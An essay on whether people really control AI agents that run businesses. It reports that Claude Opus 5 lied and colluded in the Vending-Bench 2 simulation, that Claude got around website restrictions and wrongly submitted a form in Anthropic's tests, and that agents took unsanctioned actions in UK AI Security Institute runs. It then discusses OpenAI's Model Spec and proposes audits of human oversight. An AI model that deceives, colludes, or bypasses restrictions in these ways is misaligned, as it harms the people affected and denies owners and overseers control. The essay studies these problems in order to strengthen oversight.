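Andon Labs also runs *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which models manage a vending-machine business for a year. Models are ranked only by their average final bank balance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with about $15,500, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. In July, *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that Opus 5 had lied and colluded in the simulation. An owner who looked only at the balance would have been pleased. People had set the goal and the agent had pursued it, but whether to permit lying is also a normative decision, and the agent in effect made it.

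Instructions may also matter less than the choice of model. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices chatted with Claude for about five minutes each about their reading, then sent agents to trade books for them. The agents' rankings of the books agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. When the researchers reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, the model made more difference to how well an agent negotiated than the instructions did. If that holds in larger markets, someone who rewrites an agent's instructions may have less influence over the result than the company that supplies its next model.

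On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In some cases Claude got around a restriction, and in one kind of case it submitted a form it should not have. Anthropic notified the agencies and says the cases it has found had minimal impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

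Brunnermeier describes a separate evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, so the figure does not show how often agents take such actions in ordinary use.

Anthropic's people did not prevent Claude's actions, but they found out about them and could respond. Cutting off web access is a more dependable form of control than an instruction because it works whether or not the agent cooperates, but it removes useful abilities along with harmful ones. Claudius could still run a shop after losing the power to pay, because a person could make the payments. An agent that buys from thousands of suppliers would be far less useful if a person had to make its payments, and its owner would be tempted to let it pay again.

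### What developers ask of their models

Developers have begun to write down how much their models should defer to people. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

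Under OpenAI's new Model Spec, a model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has made. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". This position is close to the argument from authority, that a town should still hold its referendum when a machine can predict the result. Under the Spec, models should also support attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, and should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act.

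OpenAI applies the same principle to its own ideals. It says that benefiting humanity is its goal, but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", because OpenAI would otherwise have to settle moral questions on a very broad scale. Its models follow a chain of command instead.

The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that they do not yet fully behave that way. Even a model that followed the Spec perfectly would be faithful mainly to the people in the chain of command. Someone who lives downstream of a factory gives its agents no instructions, so they rely on the rules on avoiding harm and on the law for protection. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI now lets users override its rule about controlling side effects, though the change may make little practical difference. The user may be the factory's owner, who may prefer not to be told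 about harm to the river.

### Shareholders, voters and the use of a veto

People who find these worries exaggerated can reply that nobody controls a large organisation by understanding everything it does. Shareholders couldn't name most of their company's suppliers, and few voters read the laws their representatives pass. They set broad goals and occasionally replace the people in charge. An owner who tells Luna to make a profit, looks at the accounts and closes the shop if it fails is doing much the same.

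The reply is right that control doesn't require approving every act. In some ways AI managers should be easier to dismiss than human ones. A company can test a replacement on last year's decisions before appointing it, and has no severance to negotiate.

But shareholders and voters depend on other people who understand the details. Auditors inspect the accounts, journalists talk to unhappy employees, rival managers offer to run the company better, and officials can refuse an illegal order. If AI systems took over these jobs as well, and most of them ran on a few models, shareholders could receive the same mistaken advice from all of them. Anthropic's experience with Cash suggests that replacing one agent with another that had the same weakness wouldn't help either.

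The value of a veto depends on what happens after somebody uses it. Suppose an owner wants to spend as close as possible to $20,000 a year on staff training, and there will be no training if she rejects her AI manager's proposal. A manager that favours more spending can propose $39,000, and she will accept, because $39,000 is $19,000 too much and nothing is $20,000 too little. If rejecting the proposal would leave last year's $10,000 budget in place, she would refuse anything above $30,000. If she could write her own proposal, she would set the budget at $20,000.

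In Drexler's division of labour, AI systems propose plans and people choose among them. This gives people more control if they can also add their own plans and have a tolerable fallback if they reject every plan. Shareholders and voters today don't always have these options. Someone with ten shares out of a billion has a vote but almost no influence, so an arrangement that resembles share ownership doesn't necessarily put people in control.

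### How to tell control from a signature

An approval rate alone is little evidence of whether a manager controls an AI agent. A manager who approves 98 of every 100 proposals may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading them. An auditor could find out which by mixing in 20 proposals that the auditor knows have serious faults. If the manager rejects 18 of them, her approval of the other proposals is some evidence that they are sound, but if she rejects only one, the agent is making the decisions.

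Auditors should also test whether people understand the options. Before choosing, the manager would write down what she expects to happen under each plan, and what she expects if she refuses them all. Afterwards she would get a fuller briefing from someone who doesn't depend on the agent, and say whether she would still make the same choice. By Brunnermeier's definition, she understood enough if the extra detail wouldn't have changed her mind. If she often would have chosen differently, the agent's summaries have been steering her, even if nobody designed them to.

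A test of human control should also check whether a firm's owner can say no to its AI agents. The firm could switch off its agents for a day, with warning and on a small scale at first, and see whether staff can keep essential work going. Hospitals and power companies would need a safer version, such as handing over one department at a time. The firm should record what refusing costs, because an owner who would go bankrupt by refusing has little more than a formal right to refuse. The test should also record how long the owner has to decide, since 30 seconds is too short to choose among ten options.

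Finally, when people refuse something, the outcome has to change. Anyone who counted only discounts would have seen their fall under Cash as a success, but an auditor who traced the money would have found the extra refunds and store credits. Similarly, an owner who bans a supplier should check whether the firm is still buying that supplier's goods through an intermediary. She could also give different goals to a random half of her shops, such as less waste in one half and shorter queues in the other. If the two halves behave alike a few months later, her goals aren't directing them. Project Swap's repeated markets applied this method on a small scale and showed that researchers can measure how much an instruction matters compared with the choice of model.

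A firm could pass all these tests for its own agents while nobody controlled what the agents of many firms did together, so the public would need its own test. If voters banned night deliveries in residential streets, for example, officials could introduce the ban in some districts first, count the vans, and check whether the agents had just moved the noise to the next street. They should repeat the test every few years, because people may pass it while experienced staff remain but fail it after those staff retire.
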